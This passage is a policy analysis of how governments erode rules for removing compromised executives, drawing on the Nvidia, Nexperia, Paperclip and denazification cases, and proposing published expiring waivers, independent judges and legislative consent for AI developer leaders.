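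The race with China was also one reported reason that officials did not act over Huang. According to Liberal.gr's *Χουάνγκ (CEO Nvidia) για την απαγόρευση από την Κίνα*, a Greek news report, the White House announced in August 2025 that Huang's company, Nvidia, would get licences to export its H20 chip to China in return for giving the government 15 percent of the sales. The official who licensed the exports therefore worked for a government that earned money from them.

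Competition with China can also make rules stricter. On November 16, 2026, four days after Huang's resignation, the Commerce Department announced rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips remotely through data centres abroad. It and the Justice Department also announced a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, Nvidia's customer in Singapore (NPR's *Nvidia board says it does not intend to reinstate Jensen Huang* (2026)). In the same month, officials helped Huang return to his post as head of Nvidia.

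The two policies are consistent if officials see foreign access to technology as the threat and the company's leader as an asset, but they conflict when a foreign government may get that access through the leader himself. Suspected ties to China caused the concern about both Tan and Huang, and competition with China was also a reason to keep their companies strong.

The cases of two chip executives are not enough to establish a pattern for AI developers. No American authority judges the fitness of AI developers' leaders, so none has yet dropped a case against one. But if the government created such an authority today, it would already be a customer of the companies it was supposed to judge, and its own defence officials would tell it that removing a successful leader helped China. Competition with a rival state can also be a reason to remove a leader. If that state has compromised a chief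 executive, keeping him in his post to win the race could give it the results.

### Five routes and their early signs

When a government begins to need someone covered by a removal rule, it usually weakens the rule before repealing it, in ways an attentive legislator or journalist can detect.

| Route | What happens | Where it happened | Early sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver | Officials let a named person stay despite the rule | Pardoned teachers in Württemberg-Baden | The reasons describe how useful the person is and say little about the risk |
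| Reclassification | Officials move the person to a milder category or rewrite the file | Paperclip, the "followers" in Germany | The finding changes although nobody has produced new evidence |
| Amnesty | A law releases a whole group | Germany in 1946 and 1954 | Officials set a date for finishing before they have tried the serious cases |
| Starved enforcement | The rule stays but too few people apply it | The German tribunals | The oldest open cases are the most serious ones |
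| State ownership | The government acquires shares or a part of the revenue | Intel, Nvidia's H20 licences | Officials negotiate a deal with the company while questions about its leader are open |

These signs are reasons to ask for the evidence, but none of them proves bad faith, and the answer will often be adequate. German prosecutors needed discretion, and the amnesties of 1946 mostly freed people who had done little. A rewritten file may correct a mistake.

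Of the ways to undo removal rules at an AI developer, understaffing enforcement would probably be the hardest to notice. A regulator with 12 investigators might lose half of them to better-paid jobs at the companies it supervises. Even if nobody replaced them, it could publish an impressive number of closed cases by choosing the easy ones. A legislature could require it to report how long its cases have been open, grouped by the seniority of the person under investigation. If the American authorities had published such figures in 1946, the delay in the serious cases would have been obvious at once.

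### Waivers that expire in public

A rule without waivers would sometimes force a government to choose between losing someone it needs and ignoring the law. The government would probably ignore the law in secret. A waiver that officials must publish gives them a legal alternative.

Suppose a regulator finds that Larkfield's chief executive lied to the board about a safety test. The defence ministry objects that Larkfield's model runs its air defences and that only he can complete an upgrade due in four months. A well-designed waiver would:

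- state what he did, which official asked for the waiver and why the ministry needs him
- cover only the upgrade, and leave releases and access to the weights to someone else
- expire after six months unless the regulator holds a new hearing
- oblige the ministry to find a replacement for him or a second supplier during that time

The ministry's duty to find an alternative matters most. An expiry date alone would not have ended von Braun's employment, because the government needed him more each year as its rocket programme grew. If the ministry has done nothing to replace Larkfield's chief executive, the regulator should be able to refuse an extension. That could leave the air defences with a worse upgrade, so the law might allow a single six-month extension.

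Publicity had some effect even in post-war Germany. In 1950, American officials pressed the state of Württemberg-Baden to dismiss teachers who had held high positions under the Nazis, after it became known that they had been reinstated. The state's minister-president had pardoned them. McCloy also describes a federal official who resigned to seek a ban on a trade union pamphlet that exposed his Nazi past. The court refused the ban. These are isolated cases, and McCloy was defending his own record. Many other former Nazis kept their posts although people knew about their past.

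A published waiver could reveal military secrets or warn a foreign intelligence service that officials have discovered its agent. The regulator could give the sensitive details to a legislative committee and publish only the person's name, the restriction and the expiry date. If even the name has to stay secret, the waiver should probably last weeks instead of months.

### A separate decision-maker

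An agency that needs a company's models should not decide whether the company's chief executive is fit to run it. Moving the decision to another body does little if the first agency still supplies the evidence. In Operation Paperclip, several departments were responsible for applying a formal rule, but the agency that wanted the scientists handled their files. A regulator of AI developers would need its own investigators and direct access to company records.

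The best recent evidence for keeping removal decisions separate from ministers' decisions comes from Nexperia, the Dutch chipmaker whose chief executive an Amsterdam court suspended in October 2025. That autumn a Dutch minister also issued an order giving the government powers over the company's decisions. In November, when China's export block was leaving European carmakers short of chips, the minister suspended his order after talks with Beijing. The court's suspension of the chief executive stayed in force. If the minister had made both decisions, the chief executive might have returned as part of a diplomatic deal.

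The continuing dispute between Nexperia and its Chinese unit did real harm. A court does not have to weigh car production or a trade negotiation against one man's conduct, which strengthens the rule but can sometimes hurt the country. A law could let ministers ask the judge for a waiver, so that they would have to support their claims about the national interest with evidence.

A body that is independent of ministers can still be unfair. Iraq's de-Baathification commission, made permanent in 2008, disqualified about 500 candidates before the 2010 parliamentary election while its chairman and executive director were both standing for a rival party alliance. Such a body therefore needs rules on conflicts of interest, and the people it disqualifies need a right of appeal to a court. In the United States, a president may also be able to dismiss the head of the body, so it is safer to give the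 final decision to a judge with a secure post.

### Consent of the legislature

A legislature can also keep for itself the power to repeal a removal rule or suspend it for a whole company. Congress had no such power in the ZTE case, so Trump could lift the ban without anyone's permission. Restoring it required a majority in both houses. The Senate passed a defence bill in June 2018 that would have restored the ban, but House and Senate negotiators dropped the clause from the final version.

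A statute could reverse that position by making any exemption lapse after a year unless Congress passes a law to extend it. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot cancel an executive decision by a vote that never goes to the president for signature, but Congress could let an exemption expire without voting at all.

Legislators can want the excluded people back as much as ministers do. West Germany's parliament passed the 1951 law with no votes against it. Requiring parliament's consent would not have changed that outcome, though the government did have to put its decision on the record. If an AI company had offices in many congressional districts, members of Congress might be the first to demand an exemption.

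Requiring consent also makes a bad rule slower to correct, as the years before Iraq's reform showed. The legislature could reduce that risk by letting the regulator narrow the rule for everyone if it excludes harmless people, but requiring a vote to exempt a particular company or its leader. Under such a law, a regulator could have let Iraq's teachers return within weeks. A president who wanted to keep a compromised chief executive in charge of a leading AI developer would still have to ask Congress.
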